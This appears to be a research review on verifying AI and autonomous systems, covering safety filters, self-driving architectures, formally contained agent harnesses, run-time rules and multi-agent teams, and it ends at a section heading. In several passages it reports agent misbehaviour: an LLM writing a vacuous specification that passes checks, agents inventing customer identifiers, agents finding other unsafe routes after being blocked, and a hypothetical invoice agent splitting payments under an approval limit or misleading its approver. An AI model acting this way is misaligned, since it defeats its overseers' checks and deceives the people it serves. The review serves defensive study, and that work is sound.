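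Many learned models also compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state. If a safe and a dangerous situation produce the same latent state, no check that uses only this state can tell them apart. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions a filter must refuse as a result, by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. For example, if 200 of 1,000 safe actions fall into cells that also contain an unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 200 to block every unsafe action in the data.

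One study compared three designs on a visual navigation task, with the same limit on the probability of accepting an unsafe action. One design added a classifier to the existing world model, another included safety labels in the world model's training, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. This result favours keeping the safety check separate from the planner's model, though it comes from a single task.

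### Interfaces that carry more than their labels

A contract about a value labelled "occupied" is useful only if the next part uses that value to mean occupied. When engineers train two parts together, the value can also carry other information. Researchers have studied this in concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features of an image, such as "has wings", and then use them to classify it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage as information in a concept's representation beyond what the true label contains.

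*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer give information about the images. A classifier that relied only on the labelled concepts should then do no better than chance. Models that passed on yes-or-no concepts stayed at or near chance, but LF-CBM, a design that passes on continuous scores, remained almost as accurate as before. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss leakage because it does not directly affect performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes.

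In a warehouse robot, a planner trained together with perception could learn to treat an occupancy score of 0.93 differently from 0.91, perhaps because the difference indicates a forklift. A person inspecting the interface would see "occupied" both times. A hand-written planner that only compares the score with a threshold ignores the difference. Passing the planner only yes or no would also remove the difference, but the planner would lose the confidence information in the score.

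### A modular agent with a fixed solver

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) tests which of an agent's guarantees still hold when its learned parts are wrong. The agent manages a portfolio of ten assets in a simulated market. One part estimates whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis, another generates possible future returns, and a conventional solver chooses the portfolio. The solver must invest all the money, put at most 25% in any asset and limit how much the portfolio changes each month. It also records evidence that its answer is optimal for the problem it received. The program then makes small adjustments and checks the final portfolio against the limits.

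Alzahrani attacked the agent in four ways, by randomising its settings, reversing its estimate of the market, bypassing the check on the generated returns, and replacing the controller with one that traded as much as possible. The agent never broke a limit. A simpler agent without a solver broke a limit in all 345 of its decisions, but it had no violations when a program moved its choices to portfolios within the limits. The protection therefore seems to come from enforcing the limits at the end, which is possible with any architecture. Alzahrani did not attack the component that sets the limits.

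Decisions that stayed within the limits could still be bad. With the controller that traded as much as possible, the portfolio's largest fall from a peak rose from 10.5% to 16.7%, although returns relative to volatility also rose. These figures come from only five simulated runs per attack.

Having separate parts helped Alzahrani find out why the agent performed poorly. Giving the agent the true state of the market made no detectable difference, but the part that generates returns may have hidden the benefit of better market estimates. That part reproduced only 29% of the true difference in average returns between rising markets and crises. Replacing its output with accurate data raised the ratio of return to volatility from 0.47 to 1.14. Alzahrani did not test the two repairs together, so it remains unresolved whether better market estimates would also help.

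Bypassing the check on the generated returns had no visible effect on the results. The largest fall was 9.9%, slightly smaller than with the check in place. An owner who looked only at the portfolio's performance would not have noticed the bypass.

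## What has automated driving shown about modular and end-to-end designs?

Unlike Alzahrani's agent, which traded only in a simulated market, self-driving cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. Some developers build them from separate modules, while others train a single network to do the whole job. Driving is therefore the closest thing to a large real-world comparison of the two designs, although the cars differ in much more than their architecture.

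### Two designs and the hybrids between them

A classic modular car is built like the modular warehouse robot, with a prediction module that estimates where other road users will go. Early systems divided the work further. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a "modular spaghetti" of separate models for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and recognizing when a light turns green.

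Tesla has gone furthest toward end-to-end design. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes one network that receives camera video, navigation instructions, sound and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, estimates that 30 seconds of input comes to about two billion tokens, or small units of data, which the network must turn into two output tokens. Training has to teach the network which input tokens matter, so that it doesn't learn, for example, to brake when tree branches move.

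Most other developers now combine the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three learned parts. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. The second, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on a road that is still passable. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. Waymo trains all three together. Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" describes this way of training, and that a network trained end to end can still have modules.

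The parts of Waymo's driving system exchange explicit lists of objects, which engineers can check, and learned vectors, which preserve details that a list would drop. The vectors create the same leakage problem as in concept bottleneck models, because testing the object list doesn't cover the other information that the third part reads from the vectors. A separate layer in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo says this layer is AI-based, so it isn't a small, provable checker like the one in the Simplex architecture.

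Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, also uses a vision-language model, but only to advise the planner. According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), safety-critical control stays in a faster system governed by formal safety rules. NVIDIA runs an end-to-end stack alongside a safety-certified perception and planning stack. Wayve promotes a single network, but its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI found no details of how that sub-system works. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) also favours a design between the modular and end-to-end extremes.

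### A formal rule for following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's safety rules. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a collision. They don't guarantee that it will never be in one, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it.

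For a car that follows another in the same lane, the worst case is that the leader brakes hard while the follower is still accelerating. The minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the follower's response time, $a_{\text{acc}}$ is its maximum acceleration during that time, $b_{\min}$ is the least braking it then applies, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest the leader may brake.

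Suppose both cars are driving at 20 metres per second. The follower takes at most 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at up to 2 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more. The leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared at most. In the worst case, the follower travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second before braking, then needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the leader stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving at the initial speed.

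If the gap becomes too small, the follower must begin braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction. The follower starts at a safe distance, and each time the gap becomes too small, this response prevents contact until the braking ends. The follower therefore never hits the leader from behind, as long as the leader doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. With several cars nearby, the follower calculates the acceleration that each one allows and uses the lowest. It doesn't have to consider every combination of positions, which is what makes shields for whole fleets take so much computation.

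The gap depends heavily on the assumed braking. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the follower should need only comfortable braking, not an emergency stop. If the follower braked as hard as the leader in the example, 12.8 metres would be enough. If the leader could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 65.4 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this assumption would prevent normal traffic. They want regulators to set the values. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in verifying RSS, notes that the rules also leave out the shape of the road, because they measure distance along the lane.

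### What the rule needs from perception

RSS works with any planner, including an end-to-end network, but it needs the positions and speeds of the other cars. If perception measures the leader's speed as 22 metres per second instead of 20, the calculated gap shrinks to 35.1 metres. If perception misses the leader, the rule requires no gap. The proof covers the planner's part of an assume-guarantee argument, and perception still needs separate evidence.

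A network that outputs only steering and acceleration doesn't supply these numbers. A developer could add a second perception system, as in NVIDIA's parallel stack, or train the network to report the other cars as well. The second option requires fewer resources, but the same mistake could affect both the driving and the check.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at most one accident caused by the car per billion hours of driving. Testing perception directly against this target would take more than a billion hours, so they propose three independently engineered subsystems that decide by majority whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem misses a danger once in 100,000 hours and raises a false alarm equally often, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong at most six times in ten billion hours. They estimate that on the order of 100,000 hours of data would then be enough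 to test each subsystem.

This saving depends on the errors being nearly independent. If 1% of one subsystem's misses coincided with another's, the two would fail together once in ten million hours, 100 times the target rate. A recording of 100,000 hours would have only a 1% chance of containing such a failure, so the data used to validate each subsystem can't show that their errors are independent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead argue for independence from how the sensors work. For example, a camera can miss an object in bad weather, when radar works well, and radar can be confused by irrelevant metal objects.

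Mobileye extends the idea to questions without a yes-or-no answer, such as where the lane is. It uses a primary system, a guardian that checks its answer, and a fallback, much as in the Simplex architecture. If their failures are independent, the combined failure rate is on the order of the square of the individual rates. Tesla instead puts two computers in each car, which run copies of the same network and cross-check each other. This protects against a broken chip, but both copies could make the same driving mistake.

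### Simulated miles

Developers of both designs test their software in simulators where other traffic reacts to the car. Explicit interfaces reduce the computation this requires. Mobileye's simulator for training the planner only has to move road users around on a map, and the company says it can generate billions of driving hours overnight. A network that drives from camera images needs simulated video. In a February talk, Elluswamy showed a learned simulator that generates eight camera views at 36 frames per second. Tesla uses it to replay earlier failures with newer software. In one example, a car had driven too close to a person walking a dog, and Tesla checked whether the newer software left more room. The replay left out a stop sign, but Elluswamy considered the omission unimportant for that test.

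Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a simulator's accuracy for one policy is weak evidence of its accuracy for another. New software might make a rare manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, and a simulator that accurately reproduced the old software's accidents might not model those drivers' reactions. The simulator can also miss the same events as the driving software it tests. Waymo says its driving software risks "grading its own homework" without a good program to evaluate it, but Waymo derives the software, the simulator and the evaluator from the same foundation model. Tesla trains its simulator and its driving network on the same data, though in different ways. An event missing from that data could be missing from both the network's training and its tests.

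### Crash records

Road statistics don't depend on the architecture. The table combines figures from Waymo's 2025 post, Fortune (2026), Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) and Tesla's *Article 39*, which presents the company's evidence for a European exemption. FSD is Tesla's driving software.

| Vehicles | Miles | Events counted | Result |
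|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, no driver | Over 100 million | Crashes with serious injuries | Under a tenth of the human rate |
| Tesla robotaxis in Austin | About 800,000 | Crashes | 14, or one per 57,000 miles |
| Tesla's European test fleet, supervised | 793,000 | Collisions due to FSD | None |
| Teslas driven manually without active safety features | 214 million | Major collisions | 250, or one per 855,000 miles |
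| All US drivers | 3.3 trillion | Major collisions | Nearly 5 million, or one per 660,000 miles |

Waymo's post doesn't explain how it made the comparison with human drivers. Fortune compares the Austin crashes with Tesla's own benchmark of one minor collision per 229,000 miles. Fourteen crashes is a small sample, but a 95% confidence interval runs from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the two figures may not count the same events, and city driving differs from average driving. The robotaxis also carried human safety monitors until early 2026, so most of these miles don't show how the network performs alone.

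The last two rows show how much the comparison group matters. Even manually driven Teslas without active safety features go 30% further between major collisions than the US average. The cars' age could be one reason. Koopman notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average covers cars more than 12 years old, and concludes that Tesla's headline safety claims don't stand up to scrutiny. Tesla acknowledges that differences in data collection could skew the US average in either direction.

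Elluswamy makes a closer comparison, saying that over 10 billion miles, supervised FSD was twice as safe as manual driving in Teslas with active safety features. But owners decide when to switch the software on and can take over when it makes a mistake, so the comparison measures the driver and the software together. Tesla's European test had no collisions in 793,000 miles, which is too few miles to show much about collision risk. The result shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below one collision per 264,000 miles.

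Even Waymo's record is short for judging the risk of fatal accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that human drivers have one fatal accident per 30 million miles. They estimate that showing a car to be a thousand times safer would take 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting the count again. Waymo's 200 million miles are less than 1% of that. Some developers also count disengagements, when a human driver takes over to prevent an accident. Disengagements are more frequent than crashes, but a car can avoid them by driving on empty roads, and they may not predict how it handles rare, difficult cases.

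None of these figures isolates the effect of architecture. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and drive without anyone at the wheel in selected cities. Tesla relies mainly on cameras and sells its software in many countries to owners who must supervise it. A fair test would change only the architecture, in the same cars on the same roads.

Waymo may have come closest to this internally. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's "safety bar at the scale that we operate". This is some evidence, but Thirumalai gave no figures, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour its own head start.

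### What European regulators accept

The European Union has approval routes for both kinds of evidence. S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* reports that in March 2026 an independent certification body found that Mobileye's system complied with Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. The audit covered Level 4 driving, in which the car needs no human driver under specified conditions. It assessed how Mobileye manages safety and did not prove that its cars drive safely.

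Tesla has relied largely on driving data for supervised FSD. EVWire reports that this includes data from about 70,000 users in five European countries between April 10 and August 24, 2026. Neither route requires a modular design. However, approval of a supervised system doesn't show whether statistics alone would be enough for an end-to-end network that drives without supervision.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that automated cars wouldn't be safe enough if they only matched the average human crash rate. That average includes crashes caused by drunk drivers and people who text at the wheel, so a car could match it and still take risks that a careful driver would avoid. They would also require developers to eliminate unreasonable risks and to state openly which risks they consider unreasonable.

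### Better driving, harder explanations

The main argument for end-to-end driving is that interfaces between modules discard useful information. In one of Elluswamy's examples, a car can drive through a large puddle or go around it in the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on whether anyone is coming and how far the car can see, which is hard to capture in separate rules. In another, a Tesla slowed when the car ahead began to skid, before that car hit a barrier. The skidding car was moving out of the Tesla's path, so a simple collision check would not have triggered braking. Elluswamy also says the first version released in China drove there without any Chinese training data.

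Tesla chose these examples, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it. Waymo's changes are more persuasive, because Waymo argues against pure end-to-end systems. It has replaced many specialised models with a few large ones, and it lets training determine much of what they pass to each other. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that no list of variables is enough to make a good driver.

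Elluswamy accepts that modular systems are easier to debug. Waymo's engineers can compare the sensor module's list of objects with what was on the road. Tesla instead has its network output detected vehicles, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene and explanations in words alongside its driving commands. If a car parks too close to another, engineers can check whether the network misjudged the geometry. An incorrect reconstruction is a useful clue, but a correct one doesn't show that the network based its steering command on it. Elluswamy also says Tesla can use some of these outputs in training and detach them when the car is driving.

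Engineers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional have developed another method, the Concept-Wrapper Network, which explains a planner's behaviour using concepts that people understand. In tests on a real self-driving car, the explanations helped the human driver better understand the planner. This could help a driver anticipate a mistake and take over, but a robotaxi without a driver would still need an automatic check.

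## What can be proved about an agent built on a language model?

A driving network outputs quantities with a physical meaning, such as a steering angle. A language model outputs text, and one of the properties people most want from it is honesty. Proving that a model is honest would require a formula for what each sentence asserts and what the model's internal activity represents as true, and nobody has one. Defining "a person is standing in aisle 7" was a similar problem, but people can at least label photographs for that, while they have no comparable way to label what a model believes.

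Size is a second obstacle. Leading language models are far larger than the image classifiers that verifiers can handle, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. Researchers can bound how often a model breaks a simple output rule, such as one against printing personal data, but only for a stated distribution of prompts.

The harness is much easier to verify than the model because it is ordinary software. It also carries out every action, so a proof about the harness can establish limits on what the agent does even if nobody understands the model.

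### A proof that holds for any model

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) treat the language model as a procedure that may return any well-formed action. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and declare the model as a method without any code. The verifier must show that the harness behaves safely for every action the method could return. The result therefore holds even if the model makes mistakes, obeys an attacker's instructions or pursues its own goals.

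Shields and the Simplex architecture use the same idea, but a shield for a robot also needs a model of how the robot moves. Here the property concerns only what the software sends out, so no model of the physical world is needed.

The proof depends on typed actions, which are commands from a fixed list with fixed fields. Suppose a company's agent handles invoices and has three of them:

- $\mathrm{Read}(k)$ opens invoice $k$.
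- $\mathrm{Ask}(k,p,m)$ asks a manager to approve a payment of amount $m$ to account $p$ for invoice $k$.
- $\mathrm{Pay}(k,p,m)$ requests that payment.

The manager approves payments on a separate page that the model can't write to. The harness keeps a set $A$ of approvals and a set $D$ of invoices it has already paid. The policy "no payment without a recorded approval" becomes a condition on every event $e$ that leaves the harness:

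$$e=\mathrm{Paid}(k,p,m)\;\Rightarrow\;(k,p,m)\in A\;\wedge\;k\notin D$$

with $A$ and $D$ as they were just before the payment. When the model returns a $\mathrm{Pay}$ action, the harness looks up the invoice, account and amount in $A$ and checks that the invoice isn't in $D$. If both checks succeed, it adds the invoice to $D$ and sends the money. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The proof is by induction on the number of actions. At the start there have been no payments, so none has broken the policy. Suppose none has broken it so far. The next action can only be $\mathrm{Read}$, $\mathrm{Ask}$ or $\mathrm{Pay}$. $\mathrm{Read}$ and $\mathrm{Ask}$ send no money, and $\mathrm{Pay}$ sends money only after both checks, so the policy still holds after that action. The policy therefore holds however long the agent runs and whatever text led to its actions.

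Real harnesses are more complicated, so Moon and Varshney split the proof between a short abstract description of the rules and a detailed model of the software. Their theorem has two assumptions, both of which Dafny checks:

1. The abstract description satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of actions.
2. The detailed model refines the abstract one. Their starting states match, and every detailed step has a matching abstract step with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding next state. If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the detailed step satisfies the real one.

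The second assumption lets us take any run of the detailed model and build, step by step, an abstract run with the same actions. The first assumption implies that this abstract run is safe, so the detailed run is safe too.

Applying the theorem to a deployed agent requires a third assumption, which Dafny can't check. Moon and Varshney call it effect exclusivity, meaning that everything the agent does to the outside world must pass through the typed interface and appear in the formal model as an event. The trusted base also includes the policy, the Dafny verifier, the compiler that turns the verified code into Python, and the small program that converts the language model's text into typed actions.

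They applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal agent framework, with four kinds of action. They proved that the agent reads files only inside its workspace, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a fixed number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the software in at most 2.5 seconds. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and such work is becoming affordable. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of 849 verification tasks for Rust programs at about $14 each.

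A language model can write a specification that is provable but doesn't restrict the agent's important actions. Moon and Varshney normally hid the code from the language model while it wrote the safety property, so that it wouldn't just restate what the software already did. In a comparison where the model could see the code, the agent's important action was reading documents, which the specification template had no field for. The model left the template's list of tool calls empty, so the statement "every tool call on the list is allowed" was trivially true. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three automatic quality checks. Someone still has to check whether the theorem restricts the actions that matter.

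### What the payment proof leaves out

The invoice agent could write a misleading request, for example by describing a stranger's bank account as a supplier's new one. If the manager approves it, the payment satisfies the policy. Moon and Varshney exclude deception and manipulation from their method because detecting them requires interpreting the text.

Permitted actions can also do harm. Suppose the company requires approval only for payments above $1,000. The agent could then send out almost $50,000 in 50 payments of $999. A limit on the daily total would prevent this, and the same method could prove that the harness enforces the limit, but someone has to think of the rule first. Similarly, if approvals recorded only an invoice number, the agent could send an approved payment to a different account.

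The guarantee also fails if the agent can reach the bank another way, such as through a general command line that could contact the bank's website directly. Adding the command line to the typed interface doesn't help much, because the action is then "run this text" and little can be proved about what the text does. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how narrow the interface is. A narrow interface suits an invoice agent better than a coding agent, which is far less useful without a command line.

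Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox for effects outside the interface. A sandbox restricts what the whole process can reach, but it usually lacks such proofs. Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let ordinary programs gain full control of a machine, went undisclosed for almost ten years, until April 2026.

### What the form of a plan allows

If a language model writes a plan, a checker can examine all of it before the agent acts, as it can with a plan from a robot's planner. How much the checker can prove depends on the plan's form.

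A checker has to translate a plan written in ordinary language into something precise. If the plan is "Go through the invoices, get approval where necessary and pay them," it isn't clear what "where necessary" means. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-5 translated plans into formal models and judged whether they met their specifications. It scored 96.3% on a measure that combines missed and false detections, but nobody verified that the formal models meant the same as the plans.

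A graph makes the order of steps explicit. Each node is a step, such as "read", "approve" or "pay", and each edge shows which step may come next. To find out whether a payment can skip approval, the checker deletes the "approve" node and searches for a remaining path from the start to "pay". The search would find, for example, an edge marked "urgent" that runs straight from "read" to "pay". Dantas and colleagues report that AgentProof, a tool for such checks, took less than a second on graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. It found structural defects in 27% of the agent workflows tested, and 55% failed a rule about human approval, though the sample was small, at 18 workflows.

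The graph still doesn't show whether the approved account is the one that receives the money. A program can show this, because it names the values that pass from one step to the next:

| Form of the plan | What a checker can establish beforehand | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Little without a translation | Whether the translation means the same as the text |
| Graph | Which steps can follow which, and whether any path skips approval | Which account and amount each step uses |
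| Program | Also whether the approved values are the ones used | Whether the values are true, and what outside tools do with them |

Programs are harder to check than graphs because no algorithm can answer such questions for every program in a general-purpose language. Engineers therefore restrict the language or add annotations that help a verifier. The verifier can then follow data through the plan, which information-flow defences against prompt injection also rely on.

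All of these checks need a plan that exists before the agent acts, but most deployed agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. An engineer can set the graph of steps in advance and let the model make choices only inside each node. This preserves the proof about the order of steps but prevents the agent from creating a new workflow when the task requires one.

### Rules that run alongside the agent

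For agents that plan as they go, engineers write rules that the harness applies to each proposed action. In AgentSpec, one system in the review, a rule can block, log or redirect an action. The check takes milliseconds, and the system prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents.

Some rules set the order of actions, such as "verify the customer's identity before opening the account". Agent-C enforces these rules as the model generates text, by ruling out tokens that would lead to a forbidden tool call. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks completed from 66.1% to 70.6%. The model completed more tasks because it produced a permitted call instead of having a forbidden one rejected.

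Someone has to write the rules, and companies usually write their policies in ordinary language. Dantas and colleagues report that, on a benchmark called Planetarium, GPT-4o without extra training translated such text correctly 24.8% of the time, and the best fine-tuned model did so 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o's output was valid in the planning language 96.1% of the time, so at least 71% of it was valid but wrong, and a syntax check would have accepted it. Both models are old and current ones probably do better, but their review found no study of open-ended tasks with an error rate below 10%.

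*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that tries to catch such errors automatically. The system, built at the security company Sondera, translates policies into Cedar, an Amazon Web Services language for writing access rules. One language model proposes the rules. Ordinary software then checks them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and a second language model judges whether their meaning is right. Only the software checks are deterministic.

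Mondl and colleagues tested the new system on an agent that works with medical records, using a policy of 88 rules. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand, and the new system covered more. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs, Cedar blocked every adversarial run that tried to change a record, but it also blocked 94% to 100% of the ordinary runs that tried to change one. In one set of ordinary tasks, 85 of 86 such runs failed the rules.

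Many of these runs did break the written policy. The two rules triggered most often require the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with and to get confirmation before changing a record. An agent that received the refusal might then have done both, but these runs were recorded, so their later actions couldn't change. The experiment therefore shows that the rules are strict, but not whether a useful agent could work under them. Cedar also evaluates each request without any memory of earlier ones, so it can enforce a rule about the order of actions only if the harness supplies the history.

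### Bounding the risk when detectors make mistakes

Many rules depend on facts that software can only estimate. Enforcing "Never send confidential files outside the company" requires a detector for confidential text, and detectors make mistakes.

One option is to treat a file or message as confidential if the detector gives it a probability above 50% of being so. This can fail when an agent combines several doubtful ones. If two messages have probabilities of 45% and 25%, neither exceeds the threshold, but the probability that at least one is confidential could be as high as their sum, 70%, if the two are never both confidential.

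*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates this worst case for a whole series of actions. In its main example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A, merges the result with file B and emails it to a supplier. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and the tool fails 10% of the time.

The email leaks something if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive. The first event can't be more likely than its less likely part, so its probability is at most 10%. In the worst case it never coincides with B being sensitive, and the total is

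$$\min(0.9,\,0.1)+0.2=0.30$$

If all three events were independent, the risk would be $0.09+0.2-0.09\times0.2=0.272$. A company that blocks emails with a risk of 30% or more would block this one under the first calculation but send it under the second.

The difference can be much larger. If a redaction tool fails 10% of the time and the agent runs it twice, the failure rate would be 1% if the two runs were independent. But it may still be 10%, because the tool will probably miss the same name again.

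An exact worst-case calculation must consider every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They prove that the resulting risk estimate is never below the true worst case, so the approximation can block a safe action but can't approve one whose worst-case risk is over the limit. On two sets of recorded agent runs, the calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

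It also caught every run whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit, and nearly all the runs it blocked were over it. A method that assumed independence missed 30% to 40% of the over-limit runs on one of the benchmarks. These results measure how well each method reproduces the exact bound, not how many leaks it would prevent. The researchers generated the detectors' error rates at random and left out runs with more than 12 facts and rules because the exact calculation was too slow for them.

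In practice, the detectors' error rates would come from tests, so they would hold only for documents like the tested ones, and an attacker could write different ones. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore have to assume that attackers can't influence the detectors' mistakes, which is a strong assumption for an agent that reads email from strangers.

Worst-case bounds on risk also become less useful as tasks get longer, because the risks add up. If an agent merges ten files that each have a 5% probability of being sensitive, the worst-case risk that the result is sensitive is 50%. With twenty files it is 100%, and the bound can no longer be used to tell a dangerous action from a harmless one. Evidence that the files are independent would lower the risk for twenty files to 64%.

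### What enforcement costs

In an experiment described in a review by Dantas and colleagues, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues conclude that agents found other unsafe routes once the checker had blocked the first, and they call this effect the verifier tax.

The original experiment gives a different impression. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The table compares agents without a checker to agents whose checker had the full safety rules.

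| Model and task | Completed without checker | Of these, safely | Completed with checker | Of these, safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

All figures are shares of all tasks. Safe completion was already close to zero without the checker, so blocking can't have caused the low rate. If anything, the rate rose slightly with the checker. The 94% figure comes from a single setting, GPT-OSS-20B in the shop.

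The checker was the same small language model with different instructions, rather than a fixed program. After three rejections in a row, the harness let the last proposal through, though this happened in only 28 runs. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, since the agents with checkers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

The most common violation was inventing information. In one case, a customer didn't want to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the database accepted it. About 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs in the shop included an invented identifier. Sah and colleagues propose, but didn't test, having the harness reject any identifier that no earlier tool call returned. With an exception for details the customer typed in, this rule depends only on the action and the recorded history, so it is the kind of rule that containment verification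 can prove a harness enforces.

A check can also help an agent finish a task. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) tested a small language model on questions that take four searches to answer. Without checks, the model answered none of ten and kept going until it hit a limit. With fixed checks outside the model, plus some calls to the model as a judge, it answered eight of ten and declined the other two. The pilot had only 47 runs, and the versions also differed in how they handled repeated actions and unreadable output, so the results can't show how much the checks themselves contributed.

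Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence in their field with GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from High to Very Low. They rate none of their nine main claims High and two Moderate: that no agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and that language models usually produce formulas with valid syntax. The other seven are Very Low, meaning further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. These include the translation accuracy, the verifier tax, the speed of graph checks and the perfect compliance of run-time rules. These ratings are somewhat generous, because the reviewers started each claim at High, whereas GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low.

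### One agent or several

Splitting a task among several language models resembles modular design, but it may not bring the same advantages. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same Claude models and found that the teams usually did worse on safety.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The two goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Each treated patient cost $4,000 and each untreated patient cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445.

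The single agent did all the work itself. In the team, a manager divided the job among eight programmers, who couldn't message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a model's result on one task did not reliably predict how a team of its copies would do on another.

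The study attributes much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part, and teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When an agent noticed missed sepsis cases, it was also less likely to try to fix them. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted statistically for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. On the recommender task, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

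Neither a group chat nor reviews by other agents reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with one programmer who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought every model's team back to the level of a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and used another Claude model to label the agents' behaviour, so it is unclear how far the results extend to other models.

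The number of agents matters less for containment verification. The theorem covers every sequence of actions, whether it comes from one model or nine, as long as the harness handles the actions one at a time. Moon and Varshney's model leaves out concurrency. If two copies of the invoice harness both checked that invoice 12 was unpaid before either had recorded a payment, the company would pay it twice.

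Rules about individual actions wouldn't have caught the sepsis teams' failure, since writing a file is harmless in itself. A harness could block the program's release until it caught 95% of cases in a test on held-out patients. This would restore a check that the teams tended to skip, but in this task it would also mean giving up the cost target, and the company would have to make that choice when it wrote the rule.

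## Which designs leave an attacker the least to work with?

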